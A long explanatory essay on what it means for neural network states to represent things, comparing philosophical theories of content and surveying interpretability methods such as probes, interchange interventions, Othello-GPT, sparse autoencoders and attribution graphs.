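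Baker and colleagues take the user of a state to be any process that the state feeds into and that performs the task in question. A state can then have more than one user. An engineer could add a second output to the wolf network that reports skiing conditions, and train only the new part. The unit would work as before, but the new part would do its task well only if the unit's activity correlated with snow. A user-based theory could allow the unit to mean one thing to the part that identifies animals and another to the part that reports skiing conditions. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case. A baby's distress may represent only the baby's own condition to the baby, but in the larger system of baby and parents, it also represents a need for help.

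The real classifier also shows that a state can have a different history from the parts of the network that use it. Ribeiro and colleagues took image features from an early layer of Inception, a network Google had already trained, and used the 20 photographs to train only a simple final step. Those photographs explain why the final step relied on certain features, but not why the features existed.

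*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics takes for granted a system that already uses its states, so it can't explain how representation first appears. At the start of training, the weights are random and the later layers don't use our unit for anything in particular. Training then changes the unit and the later layers together, so it's hard to say when the unit began to mean something, just as it was hard to say at which photograph a retrained classifier's output changed from "duck" to "goose". But we can still use the theory to work out what the unit means once training is over.

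### A network made by lightning

If content depends on history, something with no history has no content. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman meant nothing by his words and had no thoughts, because he had never learned a word or encountered the things he seemed to be talking about. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

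A similar accident could produce our classifier. If it has 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and a random number generator could in principle hit on the one that training would have produced. The unit in this network would still activate for snow, and the network would then output "wolf". On a teleosemantic theory, though, the unit would mean neither snow nor wolf, because no process had selected it for a function. An interpretationist assigns contents on the basis of behaviour, and so would treat the trained and random networks alike.

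Few real networks are like this. The copy of the duck classifier in Austin got its weights from the training in Oslo. The film company's network matches SmartCredit by coincidence, but its own history concerns viewers. Ordinary training also begins with random weights, and a unit may happen to respond to snow from the start. If training then connects that unit to "wolf" because this reduces the penalty, the unit arose by chance but stayed because it helped, as a useful mutation does.

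Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled contents at first. But as Landau and Keren explain, he thinks the states could acquire contents once Swampman began to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback. The states of the classifier made by chance could acquire contents in the same way if someone kept training it.

It is less clear what happens if the network's weights never change. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three processes that can play the role of selection in Shea's theory: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system. If people kept the network running because its answers were useful, the network might count as contributing to its own persistence. The unit would then gain content after some weeks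 of use, although nothing inside the network had changed.

That result is odd if content is supposed to explain particular outputs. The trained network and the accidental one give the same answer to the same photograph by the same steps, and "it responded to the snow" seems to explain both equally well. Someone who thinks content depends on history can reply that the explanations differ when we ask why the networks tend to be right, because training made the first network's "wolf" go with wolves, while the accidental network's match is luck.

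### Matches between states and the world

According to structural theories, states in a network might represent things the way a map does, because relations among the states match relations in the world.

A single unit that is only on or off has too little structure for this. A unit could instead have an activation of 0.2 when the snow is 4 centimetres deep, 0.5 at 10 centimetres and 0.9 at 18 centimetres. The activations are in the same order as the depths, and the differences between them also match, since each extra 0.1 of activation goes with another 2 centimetres of snow.

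The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that a match of this kind is very easy to find. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection with enough members has any structure you like, because we can always define relations that give it that structure. For example, we can define a relation that holds between a teapot and Denmark, between Denmark and the number 7, and between the teapot and 7, and in no other case. These three things then have an order that matches the order of the three activations. We can define a relation that makes any of the six ways of pairing the activations with the three things work. If a match were enough to fix what the unit represents, it would represent teapots just as much as it represents snow.

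We could rule out relations invented for the purpose, but ordinary ones also make it hard to fix a state's content. Deeper snow may go with colder weather, whiter photographs and a higher probability of wolves.

The usual reply is that the system has to use the match. Suppose a later part of the network subtracts one activation from another to estimate how much snow fell between two photographs. Activations of 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 0.4, which corresponds to 8 centimetres, and the estimate is right because differences in activation match differences in depth. The order of the teapot, Denmark and 7 plays no part in this success, so the reply rules them out as what the activations represent. It also rules out wolves in this example, but only because we stipulated that the network's job is to estimate snowfall. If the later layers used the activation to recognise wolves, the same match would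 not settle whether it represented snow or wolves. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that theories of structural representation also appeal to causal and historical relations.

Researchers who compare networks have encountered a practical version of Newman's problem. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that as networks become larger and more capable, they arrange their inputs more similarly, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on the structure of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

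Landau and Keren object that such similarity doesn't establish what either network's states are about. Two classifiers that have both learned to recognise wolves by the snow would closely resemble each other and share the same mistake. They also discuss 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Correcting for this removed much of the reported similarity, though some similarity remained at a more local level.

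### Relations among the states themselves

On a conceptual-role theory, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend such a theory in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that we can only tell whether a model has meanings by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its architecture, training data or training objective.

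Our wolf classifier has very few such relations. The unit makes "wolf" more likely and "husky" less likely, and a state meaning "snow", "wolf" or "not a husky" could do that equally well. A language model has many more. Its state for "snow" may be related to its states for "cold", "white", "melts" and "skis", and only a few concepts would fit all of these relations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that covers this debate, adds that many human concepts, such as *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*, aren't directly grounded in perception either. If these concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, a model could learn them from text.

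This theory conflicts with teleosemantics over the network made by chance. That network has exactly the same internal relations as the trained network, so on this theory its states should have the same meanings.

The main objection is that relations among states don't connect those states to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière use an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up one word after another without finding out what any of them stands for. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many sets of representations could be coherent, so something outside these relations has to explain why ours fit the world we live in. They allow that relations alone may give the meaning of words such as "and" and "or".

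Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes reference determines meaning, and they think there can be meaning without reference. They may be right that a model can grasp a good deal about the meaning of "quark" without any connection to quarks. But a state has to be connected in some way to Lucie's payments to be right or wrong about whether she paid late. Its relations to other states might give it part of its content, and causes or history might supply the rest.

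### Shea's combined theory

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* combines several of these ideas. Leaving out some refinements, we can apply the theory in four steps:

1. *Find out what the system reliably achieves.* It has to produce the outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and a process such as learning must have stabilised it. Our classifier answers "wolf" to photographs of wolves, and training stabilised this.
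2. *Find the internal steps that achieve it.* The unit comes on, and the later layers answer "wolf".
3. *Find the relations that these steps could exploit.* These may be correlations or structural matches. The unit correlates with snow, with white patches and, less closely, with wolves.
4. *Ask which of these relations explains the success directly.* The state represents whatever it has that relation to.

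For our unit, the last step seems to favour "wolf". The unit's correlation with wolves explains why the network's answers were usually right, while its correlation with snow explains this only if we add that most of the wolves stood in snow. The unit carries more information about snow, but on Shea's theory the correlation that explains success fixes the content, even when another correlation is stronger.

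The answer could change in a more complicated network whose later layers used the unit both to recognise wolves and to estimate how slippery the ground was. The unit's correlation with wolves would not explain its use in the second task, so "snow" would better describe what the two uses had in common.

The first step, deciding what the system's task is, also needs care, because the theory can't give us a content without it. On summer photographs, the classifier would answer "husky" for nearly every animal, so it recognises wolves reliably only in photographs like those it trained on. Someone could argue that what it really does is separate winter scenes from the rest. Training rewarded it for matching the labels, not for detecting winter, which counts against that description.

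### What three fields count as a representation

A researcher who reports that a network "represents wolves" may mean something less demanding than any of this. Baker and colleagues distinguish three conceptions of representation. The most permissive, which is common in computer science, requires only that a representation carry information, so anything a hidden layer computes from its input counts as a representation of that input. By this standard, our unit represents snow, wolves and white patches at once, and we don't need to choose between them.

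Neuroscientists often ask whether a simple decoder could read a property from the activity of some part of the brain. A decoder applied to our unit would identify wolves with 95% accuracy. This approach allows for error if we also assume a task. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If only information mattered, the area would represent "face or outlet", but if its task is to recognise people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation.

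This deals with the disjunction problem, but the scientist supplies the task. Our unit misrepresents a husky in snow if its task is to recognise animals, but not if its task is to find winter scenes. Baker and colleagues accept that this conception offers no way to settle disagreements about which task is right.

Philosophers are more likely to require that the state affects what the system does, and some also require a history of selection. Baker and colleagues don't think any one conception is correct for every purpose. They held an informal poll at a 2024 conference, where some researchers said they thought about representation in a more demanding sense than the one they used in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse.

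Someone looking for contentful reasons also needs evidence that a state helped to produce the output, which neither information nor a successful decoder provides. The decoder would still detect the wolves even if no later layer used our unit's output.

### The vectors of a language model

A language model has no camera, so none of its units can come on at the sight of snow. Its internal states are lists of numbers, or *vectors*, that it computes from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such a vector could be about snow itself, or only about patterns in text. They don't claim that models understand anything. (Researchers disagree about that too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of those who took part in a 2022 survey of the field thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.)

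Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body can guarantee that a model's states are about the world, and that a model may not need either. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a model learns to predict how the recordings continue. The model would connect the word "snow" with the sight and feel of snow, but it would still have only recordings, as a language model has only text.

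On one view, a language model's internal states have content only if the model has a causal connection to the world that carries information and a history that gives those states a function. In the case of snow, the connection runs through people who see it and write about it, and the model learns patterns from their writing. Such an indirect connection can be enough, just as people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any.

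The required history is harder to establish. In the 2023 version of their paper, they argued that predicting the next piece of text is a task within language and can't by itself give a vector the function of tracking anything else. They thought later training could. Human raters rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well. If the model then writes that snow is hot, it has failed at something that training shaped it to do.

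They also suggested that a prompt can create a temporary function. If a user lists some colours with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another, the examples set a standard for the answer that depends on what the colours are like. The model's weights don't change, so the function lasts only as long as the task.

The argument about raters has the same weakness as the argument about credit assessors. Raters reward what they believe, and the reward model scores answers by how much raters would probably prefer them, so the model's function could be to write what raters approve of. Raters are instructed to favour truthful answers, which is some reason to think the standard is truth instead. But they judge whole answers rather than vectors, so even if the model has the function of writing truly about snow, we would still need something like Shea's steps to find out which vector, if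 any, is about snow.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that causal relations, selection and functions are only further concepts *about* grounding, which connect descriptions with each other and never with the world. This is true of any theory, but a theory can still be correct, just as a theory of digestion that digests nothing can be right about which animals digest food.

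Goldstein and Levinstein give a reason to accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's later view that prediction alone can give vectors the function of tracking the world. Tracking the world can be a good way to predict text. A model that has read about a snowman and a warm morning will be better at predicting "melted" if one of its states correlates with snow and another with warmth.

The wolf classifier's input was a photograph of the snow, but in a language model, both the input and the word that training rewards are text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe that may help. A drop in air pressure causes a barometer's reading to fall and then causes a storm. The reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. Similarly, writers mention warm mornings and melted snowmen together largely because warmth melts snow.

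If we have to mention snow to explain why the model's predictions succeed, that is a good reason to say that one of its vectors is about snow. Someone could reply that it is enough to mention which words usually follow others in the training text. That is surely enough for a vector that helps the model close a bracket. It is less satisfying when the model predicts "melted", because it leaves out why "snow" and "melted" go together and why they would keep doing so in texts not yet written.

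## Experiments that look for contentful reasons inside networks

The snow unit in the wolf classifier was easy to discuss because we could stipulate what turned it on and what depended on it. In a real network, nobody knows this in advance. Designers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Their review covers *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies the internal mechanisms of networks to find out what they have learned.

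What would an experiment have to show before we could say that a state represents something? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a set of activations represents a property of the input:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
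- *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

In one of Harding's invented cases, the Google language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be correct, BERT must have a state that carries information about parts of speech across many sentences. Later layers must use that state to judge grammar, and in this sentence the state must wrongly represent "waltzes" as a verb.

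Harding presents the conditions as building blocks that philosophers with different theories of content can share. Whether a state meets them also depends on the task the researcher specifies. Someone could therefore find a state that meets all three and still doubt that it is about anything outside the text.

### Reading a property off the activations

Researchers usually test for information in a network with a *probe*, a small separate model that they train to predict a property from the network's activations. To test for parts of speech in BERT, for example, they run labelled sentences through it and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe to predict the labels from some of these activations, without giving it the sentences themselves, and then test it on the rest.

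Harding connects a probe's success with information in the sense we used for the snow unit. Suppose half the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, and the probe's average logarithmic penalty is 0.3 bits. A probe's average penalty can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so the activations carry at least 0.7 of the possible 1 bit of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

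A probe's score indicates the minimum amount of information present in a network, but not the maximum. A probe can do badly because it is a bad probe, even when the information is there. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that researchers have nevertheless taken poor scores as evidence that information is missing, and that what a good score shows is also less obvious than it seems.

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because it has read the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a way to check. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. The network was never trained on these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is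 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that gets 97% of parts of speech right and 92% of the random labels right has a selectivity of only 5 points, and we should attribute most of its accuracy to the probe itself.

Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes, which only multiply and add, were about as accurate at identifying parts of speech as probes with extra layers, and more selective. The probes with extra layers were more accurate at the harder task of finding which words in a sentence depend on which.

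*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this kind of control because it gives a word the same label in every sentence, even though a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word, which involves little analysis of language. A low selectivity score may therefore partly reflect how easy the control task was.

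Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. They measured how well each probe ranked successes above failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 real probes in the main comparison scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. The probes had therefore detected something besides position, but their scores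 don't show whether the model uses it.

### Changing a state to see whether it matters

The natural way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove it and see whether the network does worse. If BERT relies on a state that encodes whether the subject is singular, removing this information should make it worse at choosing the correct verb form. It is difficult to remove this information without removing anything else.

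In Harding's example, BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [blank] at us", and it correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". Suppose we change its activations until a probe can no longer tell singular nouns from plural ones, and BERT then rates the two verbs about equally likely. We expected this result, but it wouldn't show that BERT was using the information about number if our change also scrambled information about which words belong together. The same activations may carry both kinds of information, and without the second, BERT may be unable to tell whether the verb goes with "man" or "children".

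Harding asks for an intervention that makes the outputs of every plausible probe for a property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Since no one can check every probe or property, researchers can train several probes, check the properties that seem most likely to matter, and compare the intervention with random changes of the same size.

How the output gets worse also matters. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, and after the intervention it gives each 50%. We would expect this if the model no longer had information about grammatical number. If it instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer might still be worse, but it would have kept the number and lost the tense.

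Harding proposes testing for misrepresentation by correcting the suspected error. We change the state for "waltzes" so that probes classify it as a noun, leave the rest alone, and see whether BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. A sensible control would be to make the same change in some sentences that really are ungrammatical. If their scores rise too, the change may simply have raised BERT's scores regardless of grammaticality.

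The reverse experiment is to make a correct state wrong and see whether the network makes the mistake we would expect. An error induced this way shows how the network would behave if the state were wrong, but not that any of its ordinary mistakes are caused by a wrong state.

Some philosophers would leave out the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's information and use, but argues that a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. A correct state doesn't help a system that does nothing sensible with it, but the condition still helps us evaluate explanations like the one about "waltzes", that BERT went wrong because one of its states did.

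### Swapping states between two inputs

Researchers can also replace a network's internal state with the corresponding state from another input, instead of removing information. The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and colleagues have used this method, called an *interchange intervention*, to test whether a network follows a proposed procedure.

Suppose someone proposes that SmartCredit starts everyone at 700, takes off 90 points for late payments and takes off 60 for a low income. Lucie has both, so she gets 550. Her neighbour has neither and gets 700. The proposal also says that a certain group of units represents whether the applicant pays late. We run the network on Lucie's file, but put in the values that those units had for her neighbour. The result depends on what the units carry and whether later layers use it:

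| What the units carry | Do later layers use it? | Lucie's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments only | yes | 640 |
| Income only | yes | 610 |
| Late payments and income | yes | 700 |
| Late payments only | no | 550 |

Only 640 fits the proposal. A probe for late payments might succeed in three of the four cases, including the one where the information doesn't affect the score.

One pair of applicants isn't much evidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which swapping the state changes the output as the hypothesised reason predicts.

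We should count only the pairs for which the proposal predicts a change. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 pairs, both applicants pay late or neither does. The proposal predicts that the swap will not change the score in those pairs. A network whose score didn't depend on the units at all would match all 60 predictions, and the proposal would seem to fit it fairly well.

A successful swap is good evidence both that the swapped state carries the information and that the network uses it. The swap also causes an error, since Lucie's file still lists her late payments while the network treats her as someone who pays on time. Removing frequencies from the modular addition network tested for use more simply, by checking that the answers got worse.

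### A network that plays Othello

The best-known experiments of this kind used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player's new disc and another of their discs enclose a line of the opponent's discs, those discs change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on written records of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It received a list of moves and had to predict a legal next move, but it wasn't given the rules or any description of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Later researchers studied a version trained on random legal moves, so that version wasn't learning to win.

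To find out whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, while more flexible ones did much better. By Hewitt and Liang's standards, this left some doubt about how much the flexible probes had computed themselves rather than read from the activations.

The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read a square differently, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can play on the empty square because the new disc would enclose the white one. If we edit the model's state so that the middle disc is black, there is nothing left to enclose, and that move should become less likely unless another line makes it legal. The model received the same list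 of moves as before, so the edit to its state must have caused the change in its predictions.

These results are evidence for all three of Harding's conditions. The probes tested for information, and the edits tested for use. The edits also put the model in a state that misrepresented the actual game, and the model then predicted moves that would have been legal if that state had been correct.

But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes worked well if they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", rather than for the distinction between black and white that the earlier researchers had assumed the model would make. Adding or subtracting the corresponding directions in the activations was enough to control the model's predictions.

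To see why the choice mattered, let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A probe for "mine" only has to read *m*, but a disc is black when *m* and *t* are the same. Suppose a simple probe tries to detect black discs by calculating *um* + *vt* + *c*, for fixed numbers *u*, *v* and *c*, and answering "black" when the result is positive. For the two kinds of black disc, the results are *u* + *v* + *c* and −*u* − *v* + *c*. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2*c*, must be positive. For the two kinds of white disc, the results are *u* − *v* + *c* and −*u* + *v* + *c*. Neither can be positive, so their sum, which is also 2*c*, can't be positive. No choice of *u*, *v* and *c* therefore gives the right answer in all four cases.

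*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why "mine" suits the model's task. The model predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both, so it only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. An onlooker would naturally describe the board by colour, and if the researchers had tried only simple probes for colour, they might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board.

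Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, on the game. They report matching the models' states to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of it. They consider this much stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. The results make it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one model. But this accuracy is only evidence that the models' states contain information about the board, and the evidence that a model uses that information comes from the edits.

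### Concepts and single units

Researchers can compare a model's activations with the exact state of an Othello game, but it is harder to say what would count as representing a concept such as *cat* or *aeroplane*. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept the model has learned. The part must become active for instances of the concept (*coactivation*), and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's *functional role* in the model's predictions. For instance, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve addition problems without it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt the 2026 version of this definition as a working hypothesis.

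These conditions are close to Harding's information and use, but they don't include a separate condition for misrepresentation. Freiesleben means representation in the sense that *m* represents mass in Newton's equations, not in the sense that a thought represents something. Coactivation also needs a strict reading, because a unit that is always on is active for every cat, and removing it might well stop the network from recognising cats, along with everything else. To represent cats, a unit presumably has to be less active for other things.

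Freiesleben uses the definition to question the popular claim that individual units in image classifiers represent human concepts. The main evidence for it came from a 2017 method called *network dissection*. People mark the region of each photograph that shows, say, an aeroplane, and researchers compare it with the region where a unit is most active. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so an exact match scores 1.

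The researchers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Two regions of 100 small squares each would pass with only 8 squares in common, because together they cover 192 squares and the score is 8/192, or about 0.042. The best examples the researchers presented scored no more than 0.3. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors.

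A follow-up study removed units to test whether they had a functional role. Overall performance hardly changed, and performance on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn some human concepts but probably don't store each one in its own unit.

The evidence is better for concepts spread over many units. Another method that Freiesleben discusses finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, and checks whether moving along that direction changes the classifier's answers. Using this method, Been Kim and colleagues found in 2018 that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. These tests check both whether the layer carries information about a concept and whether the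 classifier uses it, and they give us something close to a reason for the answer.

### Taking activations apart

All these methods require researchers to choose a concept before they look for it. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find candidate concepts without a list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once.

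For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, and an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), has to rebuild the activation (3, 4). It can do this exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or by using only the third at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). But training penalises the autoencoder for both rebuilding errors and the total strength of the features it uses. The total is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the autoencoder learns to use the single feature.

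The example also shows how a layer with two numbers can have three features. Researchers call this *superposition*, and many think it is why single units are hard to interpret.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Ronge and colleagues, the largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for errors in computer code. That is too many for people to interpret by hand, so a second language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the description's score depends on how accurate those predictions are.

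Such a score tests only for information, because it depends on when a feature is active and not on what it does. To test for use, Anthropic's researchers changed the features and watched the output. When they asked Claude for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, it told them to walk. After they set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest observed value, it told them to walk across the bridge. The change fits the feature's label, but the model had never reached such a value on its own, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does.

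Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results with a public model, Llama 3.1, but found that the effect of changing a feature depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context. The labels given to features may be wrong too. Barez and colleagues' review also discusses features that never become active, features that duplicate each other, and sets of features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

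Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using refusal as an example:

- *Association.* Certain activations go with the model's refusals.
- *Intervention.* Changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- *Counterfactual.* On this particular prompt, a certain change would have made it refuse.

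Evidence for one kind of claim isn't enough to establish the next. A feature's description is based on associations, even if its name suggests more. If removing a group of features changes the behaviour, that is evidence from intervention, but it doesn't show that this group is *the* mechanism, since removing a different group might have had the same effect.

Lucie is asking the third kind of question, about what would have happened to her own score. In one way this is easier to answer for a network than for a person, because the bank can run SmartCredit again on the same file with one state changed. But it is hard to know that the change affected only what the state represents about late payments, which is the problem Harding raised about the man and the children.

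### From Dallas to Austin

A feature for late payments would give Lucie only part of an explanation, because she would also want to know how that feature led to the score. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to trace how features led to a single output.

To make an attribution graph, researchers replace parts of the model with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, chosen so that the new parts give nearly the same outputs as the old ones. For a particular prompt, they can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. For example, a feature with a strength of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2. They draw the features as points and the contributions as lines, then remove those that make little difference, which may leave a graph small enough for a person to read.

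In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The model could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have simply learned that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin". The attribution graph contained a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

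The graph describes the replacement parts, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They turned down the features for Texas and put in features for California taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping the Texas features for California ones works like an interchange intervention. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model gave the answer that would be right for a city in California. If the Texas features had only made the word "Austin" more likely, we would expect removing them to weaken that answer, but it is less obvious why adding California features should produce California's capital. The experiment tested both whether the features carried information about the state and whether the model used it, and the error was the kind we would expect if the model were working from the wrong state. This is one of the clearest cases so far of an internal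 state that looks like a reason for an output.

This example may not be typical, since Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only a minority of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph leaves out much of the calculation, partly because the replacement parts don't match the originals exactly.

### States that work like beliefs

The Dallas experiment suggests that the model had a state about Texas. A model could have such a state without having one that represents Dallas as being *in* Texas, which could be true or false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what it would take for a model to have internal states that work like beliefs. They look for a way that the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They give four standards, which a state can meet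 to different degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be right about most things that we expect the model to know. If the model's success has nothing to do with getting things right, there is little point in saying that it has beliefs. But we can only measure accuracy on settled facts, and true statements of those facts tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online. A probe may have picked up one of these properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy. Its data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

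*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its mark. We can test this without knowing the facts. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model wouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But coherence alone is too easy to achieve. The beliefs of most Westerners may be nearly as coherent as the truth, and so are the claims that would be true in some imaginary world.

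*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. If it does, researchers can train a probe on cities and numbers, where they know the answers, and use it on subjects where they don't. The evidence is somewhat discouraging. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

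This doesn't obviously count against the model's having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is a practical requirement, and that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Failing this requirement makes beliefs harder to find, but researchers might find them with better tools.

*Use* requires the marks to affect the output in the way that beliefs would. In an invented example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. We then change its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it recommends the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test on real models. They asked the models whether a statement was true, and changed the activations that seemed to mark it as true or false, to see whether the models' answers got worse.

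Testing for beliefs is harder than testing for the use of information about singular and plural nouns, because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. A model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest model does, but it will write different things. So we can't predict how changing a belief should affect a model's behaviour without also knowing what the model is trying to achieve.

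Two of these standards, accuracy and use, are close to Harding's conditions of information and use. Herrmann and Levinstein don't add a condition for misrepresentation because they think a state that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity are extra demands that make sense for truth but wouldn't for grammatical number.

### From concepts to propositions

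Even if we had a reliable mark for truth, we would still need to know what the model had marked as true. The philosopher David Chalmers takes up this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks interpretability research has mainly studied concepts, such as *Texas* or *the Golden Gate Bridge*. But we usually explain what people do by their attitudes to propositions, which are what whole sentences express. For example, we say that someone believes that it is raining, or wants to stay dry.

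Chalmers proposes a research programme to find such attitudes in AI systems. Its main challenge is *thought logging*, his term for building a tool that records a system's important attitudes as they change over time. An entry might record that the system gives a high probability to a certain proposition or has a certain goal. Chalmers doesn't think anyone can do this yet. Probes can detect an attitude to a proposition that researchers have chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody was looking for, but these look more like concepts than attitudes to propositions.

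Suppose the bank's chatbot reads a conversation in which Lucie says that her neighbour pays late and that she always pays on time. A list of active features might include Lucie, the neighbour, late payment and prompt payment. The list would be the same if Lucie paid late and the neighbour paid on time. The chatbot could answer differently in the two cases, so it must somehow keep track of who did what, but we couldn't tell how from the list.

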